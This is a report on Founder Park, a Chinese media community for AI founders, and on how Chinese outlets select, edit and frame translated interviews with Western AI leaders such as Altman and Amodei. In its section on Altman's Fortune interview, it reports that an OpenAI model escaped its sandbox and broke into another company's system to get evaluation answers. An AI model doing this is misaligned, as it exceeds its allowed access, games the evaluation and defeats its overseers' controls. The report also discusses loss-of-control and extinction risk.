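# Founder Park's Chinese translations of interviews and essays by Western AI leaders

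## What Founder Park is and whom it writes for

Founder Park is a community and media channel for people who start AI companies. GeekPark (极客公园), a technology media and events company in Beijing, runs it. Chinese technology outlets translate many of the interviews, podcasts and essays in which Western AI leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, explain what they are building and what worries them about it. A Chinese reader may never see the English original, so it matters who translates it and for whom. Founder Park is an interesting case because many of its readers have companies that depend on what those leaders do next.

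### GeekPark

Zhang Peng, also known in English as Jack Zhang, founded GeekPark in 2010, a year after starting the magazine Business Value. SXSW's *Peng Zhang*, a speaker biography for the technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas, lists the company's aims as discovering promising start-ups, promoting geek culture and speeding up innovation in China. GeekPark pursues these aims through online content, regular events, consulting for start-ups and investment. Participants supply these descriptions to SXSW, so this is more or less GeekPark's own account. Its events include IF, a yearly innovation conference. A short World Economic Forum biography of Zhang describes GeekPark as the first organisation to bring the geek concept to China, which is hard to check and reads like promotion.

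GeekPark is plainly a participant in the industry it covers, which matters for how one reads its journalism. *Salon with Founder of Xiaohongshu & BAAI & GeekPark*, an invitation from Global Ready Community, a network that GeekPark incubated for entrepreneurs working across borders, credits Zhang with an early investment in the electric-car maker XPeng. It is unclear whether any of the money was GeekPark's. The invitation also names Alibaba, ByteDance, 360 and Xiaomi as GeekPark's backers, but doesn't explain what form the backing takes. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi all build AI models. None of this shows that a backer has ever influenced an article.

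Before the AI boom, Zhang was mostly interested in bringing ideas from China to the United States. Tennant (2017), in *China, U.S. Can Learn from Each Other, Chinese Tech Entrepreneur Says*, described Zhang as being on a mission to bring Americans up to date on how technology had changed Chinese society. Founder Park's translations bring the ideas of American AI executives to Chinese founders.

### From events software to AI

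Founder Park was publishing by 15 September 2022, about two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That day, it published an interview on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, with Chen Yue, the founder of Gotin, which makes software for online events. The text survives in 网易's *有了 Gotin* (2026), a later copy on the portal NetEase (网易). The interview is part of a series called Founder 100. It uses the fashionable word "metaverse" but mostly covers practical business questions, such as how to win large customers, how Gotin differs from Zoom, and how 15 people can run 300 online events in a year.

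The layout shows how much Founder Park's editors add around a speaker's words even when no translation is involved. They start with a one-line summary, an introduction with Chen's best lines in bold, and six numbered takeaways. They then present the questions and answers in numbered parts with headings. A busy reader could stop at the takeaways and come away with the editors' view of what mattered.

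By the following spring the subject had become AI. Founder Park's *互联网惊现 AI 鬼城，上万 AI 发帖聊天，人类禁止入内，这一天终于来了* (2023; roughly, "An AI ghost town appears on the internet") is about Chirper, a social network on which only AI accounts could post. It came out on 24 April 2023, three days after the earliest trace of the site that the writers could find. Part of the article relays, in Chinese, comments from Hacker News, an English-language forum popular with programmers. One commenter had seen the AIs discussing drug recipes, and another quoted the line from *The Terminator* about Skynet becoming self-aware. This is a small-scale form of translation, and it brought the forum's unease to Chinese readers, though mostly to add colour to the article.

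### Readers and business

Founder Park's best account of its own purpose is a text it wrote for a gathering of Chinese founders in San Jose during Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026. It calls itself GeekPark's "incubated founders' community" and a "Forward Camp for entrepreneurs and product leaders" in every technology cycle, "including today's AGI era". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The WeChat account comes first in its list of services. The others are founders' groups, closed-door workshops online and in person, a marketplace where early products can find their first users, and programmes to help companies sell abroad.

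Founder Park also stated its purpose in one of its own articles. In the spring of 2025 it interviewed investors at ten funds, and on 6 May it published the result as one very long piece, which survives in 网易's *中国 AI 投资人* (2026) ("China's AI investors"). The editors hoped the piece would give AI founders useful ideas and help close what they called, in English, the "context gap" between investing and running a start-up. They put the full individual interviews in a shared library on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software.

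The 25 headings in that piece's contents list are a fair sample of what Founder Park thinks its readers worry about. They cover what DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer, really changed; what happens to companies that build workflows on top of a model if the model itself becomes the product; whether annual recurring revenue means anything for a young AI company; and why AI companion toys keep going wrong. No heading concerns safety or regulation. That is weak evidence about Founder Park as a whole, since venture investors are an odd group to ask about either, but it does show that the main focus is commercial.

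How many people read all this is much less clear. The figures that GeekPark's organisations give are for guests and members:

| What the figure counts | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Builders at each AGI Playground in Beijing, 2023 to 2025 | more than 1,500 | Visit Singapore |
| Seats planned for AGI Playground in Singapore, August 2026 | 400 to 500 | Visit Singapore |
| Guests at the San Jose gathering, 2026 | 44 | Founder Park |
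| Members of GeekPark's cross-border network, undated | more than 400 | Global Ready Community |

A WeChat article can spread far beyond these groups, so the table gives little indication of a translation's reach. It is more useful for understanding the core audience, a small group that Founder Park meets in person.

The business seems to rest on that closeness. Co-hosts of the San Jose evening included a venture fund, a Google Cloud reseller and Agora, which sells real-time audio and video tools to developers. An investment manager from Agora's Chinese business, 声网, had joined the 2022 Gotin interview as Gotin's partner and spoken warmly of the product. As often happens in trade media, companies that want founders as customers both speak in Founder Park's articles and host its events. The articles presumably help attract people to those events.

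### AGI Playground

The largest of those gatherings is AGI Playground, which Founder Park started in Beijing in 2023 and held there every year through 2025. In 2026 it went abroad for the first time, to Gardens by the Bay in Singapore on 3 and 4 August. Visit Singapore's *AGI Playground 2026 @Singapore* promotes it as a place where founders, engineers and operators "come to build", with "no pay-to-play stages". Going by the seats on offer, the Singapore edition was planned to be much smaller than the Beijing ones, though actual attendance may have differed.

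The event's network of speakers and guests draws on both countries' industries, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia as well as the Chinese model developers Moonshot AI and MiniMax and the robot maker Unitree. A week before the opening, Founder Park's *全议程来了！景鲲、刘靖康、OpenAI、AMI Labs，还有50+投资机构，都在这里！* (2026) ("The full agenda is here!") advertised OpenAI and more than 50 investment firms in its headline. So Founder Park has some direct contact with the companies whose leaders Chinese outlets translate. But the event is promoted as a place to build products and raise money, and a conference slot is not the same as an exchange about risk.

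GeekPark's smaller meetings have a similar slant. The advertised topics of its Global Ready Community salon, a twelve-seat event in Palo Alto, were AI in social commerce and how start-ups can expand overseas. One guest was Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main AI research institutes.

### How an article travels

Founder Park publishes on a WeChat public account, a publication inside the app. Subscribers receive new articles and share them with friends and group chats. Other sites also copy the articles. At the foot of the AGI Playground notice, Founder Park gives a WeChat contact for asking permission to reprint its original work.

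The business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) credits its source carefully in its repost of *北京五道口AI原点社区* (2026), an article about a building full of AI start-ups near Tsinghua University. The credit line names the WeChat account that published the piece, links to the original, and gives the writer and the editor. But above the credit line is a long summary under five headings, which Huxiu apparently added. Anyone judging how an outlet framed a speaker's words therefore has to check first whether the framing came from that outlet.

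Founder Park's articles are harder to trace, because old ones reappear on portals with new dates and other outlets' names. Within fifteen hours on 28 and 29 September 2026, at least four appeared on NetEase and another portal, Sina, credited to GeekPark, in what looks like a bulk upload. They included the 2022 interview about events software, now under a banner that reads "Observing the new AI wave", and the AGI Playground notice, which still gave the event as seven days away although it had ended eight weeks earlier. On Sina, the Chirper article is credited first to a rolling-news account, then to GeekPark, then to Founder Park beside the new date. The original source appears below these credits, in the line 本文首发于 Founder Park 公众号 ("this article first appeared on the Founder Park public account"), with the true date in 2023.

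This makes translations harder to trace. A search by date will put an interview years too late, and a search by author may turn up GeekPark or a portal. A text search will miss some material because it was published as images. The agenda for Singapore is a series of pictures, and so is the whole body of 极客公园's *从认识彼此，到一起做有价值的事* (2026), a GeekPark notice on Sina, although its byline links back to WeChat.

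### What 编译 means

Chinese outlets often label a translated article 编译, which roughly means "edited translation". The first character means "edit" or "compile", and the second means "translate". The label usually appears in the credits. The credits of Founder Park's investor piece list staff names with the labels 采访 (interview) and 编辑 (editing).

The label 编译 ("edited translation") means that a text was translated from another language and edited. The editor may have cut or reordered the text, merged answers, or added headings and an introduction. The label sets no limit on these changes, so it can appear both on a nearly complete translation and on one that keeps a fifth of a long podcast. Readers can therefore infer very little about a speaker from what an edited translation leaves out. If Altman discusses regulation for ten minutes and the Chinese text omits it, readers can't notice the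 gap without going to the original, which those who depend most on the translation are least able to do.

### Why a founder would read the translation

Language is only part of the reason this audience reads translations. Founder Park's investor piece leaves many English terms untranslated ("Day One", "pivot", "early adopter"), and the invitation to Chinese founders in San Jose is entirely in English. People close to the centre of the community can probably follow an interview with Altman in English, but they may not have three hours to listen to it. The translation filters the material for them, so the editor's choice of what to include matters even more than the accuracy of the sentences.

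The wider circle of would-be founders probably relies more on translations. At the building near Tsinghua that 虎嗅网 describes, anyone can join a weekly evening of AI-assisted coding for the price of a coffee. The regulars include an undergraduate who thinks university teaching lags behind the field and a serial founder who turned to AI after starting more than ten businesses. Many come more to calm their fear of missing out than to make deals. It is unknown whether they read Founder Park, but a same-week Chinese translation of a Silicon Valley interview would be useful to people like them.

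Access is the other reason. China has blocked YouTube on the mainland since 2009, and many of the long interviews appear there first. Hong Kong Web Developers' *Beyond Translation*, a notice for a talk to programmers, lists the Great Firewall (the state's system for filtering foreign internet traffic) and blocked APIs (the interfaces programs use to call each other) among the ordinary obstacles to running a web app in mainland China. The Western labs have added their own limits. OpenAI began cutting off API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Many founders get round the firewall with a VPN, and a ban on using Claude doesn't stop anyone from reading an essay by Amodei. But the blocks make the originals slower and more awkward to reach, which is enough to send a busy person to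 the Chinese version.

Founder Park's stated purpose is to support people building AI companies. Neither of the statements above mentions translation or AI safety, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A founder whose product runs on another company's model wants to know what that company will release next, what it will charge, and which applications it plans to build itself. Interviews with the heads of the labs are among the few places to find out. An editor serving that reader would keep the passages on products and strategy and might well cut the ones on misuse or loss of control.

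There is, however, a decent argument that a good editor would keep the passages about danger. When Western executives talk about danger, they often also talk about China and who should have access to chips and models. Anthropic gave security as its reason for the 2025 ban. A Chinese founder who skipped those passages would miss some of the most commercially important sentences in the interview.

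## Which interviews and essays Founder Park translated, and how

We could not trace to Founder Park any Chinese translation of an interview with, or essay by, Altman, Amodei or any other leader at OpenAI or Anthropic. Some may well exist, possibly on GeekPark's own site, Sina or NetEase. Any published only on WeChat would be harder to find. Amodei's name also complicates the search, because Chinese outlets write it as 阿莫代, as 阿莫代伊 or in Latin letters, and a search for one spelling can miss the others.

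So it is unclear how Founder Park handles these leaders' remarks on AI safety, or Amodei's remarks on China and chip export controls.

### The OpenCode interview

The closest thing to a translated interview under Founder Park's name is a piece about OpenCode, an open-source coding agent (a program that uses an AI model to write and change code). It is available as 虎嗅网's *1300万月活、近6000万美元ARR* (2026), a repost of 31 July that credits Founder Park as the author and links to its WeChat account. The speakers are OpenCode's chief executive, Jay V, and its co-founder Dax Raad. They run a start-up that has to coexist with the big labs, so the piece is weak evidence of how Founder Park would treat Altman, but better evidence of how its editors handle foreign interviews in general.

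They didn't translate a single conversation. In the introduction, the editors explain that they took the two founders' main views from several podcasts and interviews over the previous six months, hoping to give a complete picture. Their verb is 整理, roughly "sort out" or "put in order", and they don't name the podcasts there. They then present the material as questions and answers under numbered headings, with an interviewer who appears only as "Q". It opens like any other interview. Q asks how OpenCode began, and Raad answers that an earlier project, SST, became profitable around February 2025, which gave the team a chance to stop and think about what to do next. (The editors spell his name "Radd" here, though they had it right in the introduction.)

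For a founder who wants to understand OpenCode in twenty minutes, this is probably more useful than a faithful translation of any one podcast. But a reader of that opening exchange can't tell who asked the question, on which programme, or when. Those omissions would matter more with the head of a lab, whose views on risk or regulation may shift within months. Even a single interview's release date can mislead. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO访谈* (2026), a repost from a different WeChat account, includes a note that an Amodei interview released on 16 May had taken place in January. If an editor merged several such interviews without dates, readers couldn't tell whether Amodei had changed his mind.

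Founder Park's framing is commercial. Its headline gives OpenCode's 13 million monthly users and nearly $60 million in annual recurring revenue, then raises the question of how OpenCode grew in the gap between Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. 虎嗅网 kept this headline almost unchanged, so the emphasis is Founder Park's own. In the introduction, the editors call OpenCode somewhat underrated and ask what room is left for others now that every model company sells its own agent, a worry that also recurs in the 2025 investor piece. They answer that competition between models will keep getting fiercer and that the biggest winner will be whoever stays open and neutral, which they present as OpenCode's bet.

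The introduction describes Anthropic as a supplier that cut off access. In January 2026, Anthropic barred users from running their Claude subscriptions through OpenCode. The editors give no reason for the ban and treat it mainly as lucky for OpenCode, because it got people talking about the product and helped the company behind it quickly secure support for ChatGPT subscriptions. This angle suits readers who build on other companies' models.

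The five-point summary above the byline is probably 虎嗅网's own addition, as in its other reposts. The points are about:

- how the ban helped OpenCode grow
- the value of staying neutral between models
- "model orchestration" (模型编排), in which a main model divides up a task and hands the parts to cheaper models
- profit margins of 80 to 90 per cent on inference, meaning running models for customers
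- the limits of AI coding

The closest they come to a warning is that teams that rely on AI to add features quickly can build up technical debt, the shortcuts in code that someone has to fix later. None of them concerns misuse, loss of control or regulation, but the makers of a coding tool shouldn't be expected to say much about those subjects, and a summary can leave things out.

### Amodei interviews from other accounts

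Chinese versions of Amodei interviews are fairly easy to find. The May repost was a digest by an account called 划重点KeyPoints. A month later, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈* (2026) carried a version from another account, Web3天空之城. That account had labelled its article 全文版 ("full-text version"), but the site removed the label from the headline and kept it only in the credit line.

Neither version can substitute for a Founder Park translation, because each account makes its own editorial choices. For example, Web3天空之城 put a note before its list of key points, which warned that Amodei's remarks have always been rather unfriendly to "the great power of the East" and told readers to judge for themselves. Founder Park might have added a similar note, printed his remarks on China without comment, or cut them.

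## How Founder Park compares with other links between Chinese and Western discussion

Founder Park's many competitors include the two WeChat accounts that translated Amodei's interviews into Chinese, Tencent's technology news channel, several outlets for founders and investors, and Zhidx (智东西), a trade site that labels many of its articles 编译.

Z Potentials covers start-ups and venture capital, and its readership is probably the closest of these outlets to Founder Park's. Its *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan：不要追热点* ("Don't chase trends"), published on 13 September 2026, is a Chinese version of an August conversation between Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture firm a16z. The editors open with five quotations, much as Founder Park opened its 2022 Gotin interview with takeaways. Tan advises founders to trust what they know first-hand and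 thinks it reasonable for a chief executive to spend $50,000 to $100,000 a year on running AI agents.

Danger comes up only as an engineering problem. Tan recalls that many people thought OpenClaw, an AI agent, might wipe a computer, and that the founder of the fintech company Brex built a safety layer to deal with this. Acharya asks when "recursive self-improvement" stops working, by which he means a company's agents repeatedly correcting their own instructions. Tan answers by discussing conflicting facts in the company's files. A day later, Chinese readers could find Altman using nearly the same phrase for something that might take control of the future away from humans.

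### Altman's Fortune interview in Chinese

Alyson Shontell, editor-in-chief of the American business magazine Fortune, interviewed Altman for an hour on Friday 11 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had warned that week that AI might well kill everyone by 2030. The video of the interview, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), came out on Saturday. By Monday morning in Beijing, Huxiu was carrying a Chinese version by 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology, the news channel mentioned above), *奥特曼：我们不急于2026年上市，OpenAI没解决对齐问题* (2026) ("Altman: we're in no hurry to go public in 2026, and OpenAI hasn't solved alignment").

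Huxiu reposted Tencent's Chinese version about a day and a half before Fortune published its own transcript, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), so Tencent's editors probably worked from the recording. One small detail supports this. In their version, Altman says we are at a point on the curve "today", a word that Shontell also quotes but that Fortune cut from the transcript.

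A note above the questions describes the text as a selection, with cuts and adjustments that don't change the meaning. This is more informative than the label 编译 alone, but it doesn't indicate how much was cut. The opening answers that can be compared with Fortune's transcript are translated closely, nearly sentence for sentence.

The first three of the interview's four parts cover extinction risk, control, and an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into another company's system to get the answers to an evaluation. The fourth covers business. The editors' introduction puts the postponed stock-market listing first and a robot demonstration planned for 2027 second, ahead of the sandbox escape, so someone who reads only the introduction would think the interview is more about business than it is.

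Altman made the statement about alignment when asked about Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants to use stronger AI to help with alignment but concedes that no satisfactory theory of it exists yet. In the Chinese text, Altman says that neither OpenAI nor any other lab has solved alignment. He adds that rumours to the contrary make him nervous, and warns against assuming that what works at one level of capability will work at the next. The headline keeps only the part about OpenAI, so his remark about the whole industry reads like an admission about one company.

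Fortune left this admission out of its list of highlights, so the Chinese outlet gave this safety point more prominence than Fortune did. The English coverage is broadly consistent with the admission. Shontell describes a possible slowdown to let alignment catch up with capabilities, which would make little sense if Altman thought alignment was solved.

Altman also did promise to pause, but the editors made the promise firmer, as they did with his remarks on money. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) gives the English wording on the listing. The other two English entries below are Fortune's summaries of what Altman said.

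| Subject | In English | Altman's answer in the Chinese text | Chinese headline or introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | "I would say not 2026" (Ma) | "I can say that we won't go public in 2026" | OpenAI will "absolutely not" go public in 2026 |
| Training | OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case (Fortune) | If we can't show that a model is controllable and safe, we shouldn't train it | OpenAI would sooner pause, and will never let AI improve itself beyond human control |
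| Investors | He would stand up to them if he needed to pause or stop (Shontell) | An imagined speech to investors, in case a pause is needed | "For humanity, we must give up short-term financial gains" |

The translated answers are fairly faithful, but the framing changes "should not" to "never will" and turns a hypothetical into a plain statement. The difference between an opinion and a commitment matters quite a lot to a founder deciding whether to believe OpenAI would really stop. Huxiu cut the line about humanity from the headline but printed the original headline in its credits.

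Other parts match the English reports well. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "an ill-advised moment to go public" and reports his doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction. The Chinese version includes both remarks, along with his acknowledgement that AI could escape human control, which Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) also highlights.

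There are a few slips. In the Chinese text, the interviewer is the first to call a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone unacceptable, and Altman oddly replies that every week is crazy now. In Fortune's transcript, she only thanks him for coming after a wild week. I suspect the podcast opened with a clip of Altman and somebody merged it with her first question.

The editors also wrote that Amodei published his call for a slowdown just before the interview, but he made it on Saturday, the day after, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026). Altman later backed Amodei in a post, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. The introduction separates that post from the interview, but Huxiu's summary combines them, as if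 Altman had endorsed the slowdown in the interview.

### The missing passage on China

The largest gap concerns China. Fortune lists global coordination among the interview's main themes, including why Altman thinks the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete. None of the 19 questions in the Chinese version is about this. The Chinese version also omits Altman's hint of a pact between the labs, which Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, treated as the main news. It keeps only one mention each of government guardrails and closer coordination between labs, and half a sentence on urgent international coordination.

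The editors may have left this theme out only for length, since they cut an hour of talk to make it short enough to read on a phone. Politics is another possible reason, because Fortune's coverage of the theme mentioned Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and Chinese commercial outlets are careful with foreigners' remarks about Xi. The text doesn't show why the editors left it out.

The cut matters either way, because readers in China learned that the head of OpenAI fears losing control of AI, but not that he wants their country involved in preventing it. The account that translated Amodei in June warned readers about his unfriendliness to China, but this friendlier message from another Western AI leader didn't reach them.

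### Access to safety arguments, or selection for business

Even so, the Tencent case is decent evidence that translation can widen access to safety arguments, because readers got the reasons for concern as well as the warnings. Altman distinguishes weak and strong forms of recursive self-improvement. He says the weak form is already happening, when models generate training data or help engineers, while in the strong form models would build their successors with no human input. The interviewer quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a new member of OpenAI's safety committee, who thinks that superintelligence without stronger alignment would permanently end human control and probably kill most people. She also raises Elon Musk's point that chimpanzees can't control humans.

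Altman replies that an iPhone does what people want even though they don't understand every layer of it. His reply seems weak to me because an iPhone isn't trying to achieve anything. But a Chinese reader with no English could have reached the same view from this text, which is a fair test of whether the text conveys the argument.

Tencent's channel serves general technology readers, and extinction was the main AI story that week, so an editor could hardly have run this interview without the safety passages. Outlets for founders make their main choice earlier, when they decide which interview to run. Z Potentials chose the Tan interview that weekend, and Founder Park chose the OpenCode interview in July. Both are sensible choices for people building products, but they contain almost nothing about misuse or loss of control.

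Two articles can't establish a policy, particularly as neither features the head of a lab. A proper test would look at the interviews each outlet passed over. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August that he worried about a few companies or people ending up in control of AI. He stressed a different fear to Fortune, so readers who see only one of these interviews in translation would miss one of his worries. The fear he described to Senra is perhaps more pressing for founders whom American labs have already cut off.

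### An older habit

Chinese entrepreneurs were reading translated books about Silicon Valley long before WeChat. *The China Tech Canon*, Wang's essay in the magazine Asterisk, begins with Lei Jun as a computer science student in Wuhan in 1987. He read a crudely printed translation of *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the early personal computer business, and stayed up for nights dreaming of a world-class company. He later founded Xiaomi, which GeekPark names as one of its backers.

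Each generation continued the pattern. Zhang Xiaolong, who created WeChat, told product managers at Tencent that their knowledge was incomplete if they hadn't read Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*. Wang Xing of the delivery company Meituan recommends Peter Thiel's *Zero to One* and uses its questions. In 2016, posters for a biography of Musk covered a Beijing subway line.

Adding commentary to translations also has a history in China. Wang describes Chinese editions with four or five prefaces, in which entrepreneurs compete to show how close they are to Silicon Valley's ideas. The Chinese edition of James Gleick's *The Information* had forewords by Lei and Zhang, among others. The editors' introductions on WeChat are a more modest version of these prefaces, but they matter more because readers may not go on to the text.

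The American books Wang lists are mostly about founding companies, managing them, or where technology is heading, and none is about AI risk. This is weak evidence, because Wang set out to describe what drives entrepreneurs, but it suggests that commercial selection is much older than Founder Park.

### Evidence of reach

Founders name the books and sometimes hand them out to staff, which is evidence of the books' influence. I found no Chinese founder or researcher who credits a Founder Park translation with changing a decision or a view, and no readership figures for any of the translations.

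Huxiu's reposts are the best substitute, since they show that editors elsewhere thought a piece worth running. But Huxiu also took the Altman interview from Tencent and the Amodei interviews from two smaller accounts, so a repost doesn't distinguish Founder Park from other sources.

Wang quotes the host of the American podcast BG2, who claims that Chinese founders and investors study the West "to a nauseating degree" and "listen to all the podcasts". This is one outsider's impression, but it suggests strong demand for Western interviews. If founders do listen to all the originals, though, they have less need for translations.

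### Traffic in the other direction

The case for Founder Park as a bridge is weaker when it comes to bringing Chinese ideas to the West. Wang finds the whole exchange lopsided, with Silicon Valley exporting many ideas and little Chinese thinking about technology reaching the West at the same scale or depth.

Founder Park translates Western AI leaders into Chinese, while the American newsletter ChinaTalk has translated Chinese ones into English. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and the model developer Zhipu held a summit in Beijing with leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent. A Chinese account called Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心) released a transcript, which ChinaTalk translated as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In it, Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, admitted that China's gap with the United States might be widening, and Lin Junyang of Alibaba put American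 computing power at ten to a hundred times China's.

This is also an edited translation, but the editors name the account that supplied the transcript, say they cut the 40-page discussion by half, and put their own comments in square brackets so readers can tell them from the speakers' words. Founder Park's OpenCode interview does none of these things, and its questioner is anonymous and its podcasts are unnamed.

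ChinaTalk also selected material for its readers. The highlights at the top are about competition with America, business models and appetite for risk. In the opening talks, the passage closest to the subject of safety summarises Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, quoting output from his company's own model: abandoning AGI would mean abandoning the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not halt progress. Altman made a similar point to Fortune, saying he would never go back to life in 1500, but he also expressed willingness to pause.

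GeekPark's own English material consists mainly of event invitations. Its Global Ready Community has held more than 40 sessions, all private, so what participants said was not made public. The host and both guests at its Palo Alto salon were Chinese, and the organisers preferred people working on e-commerce or consumer applications. The advertised topics did not include risk, although one guest, Zhang Hongjiang, had signed a joint statement on AI dangers in March 2024 with Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.
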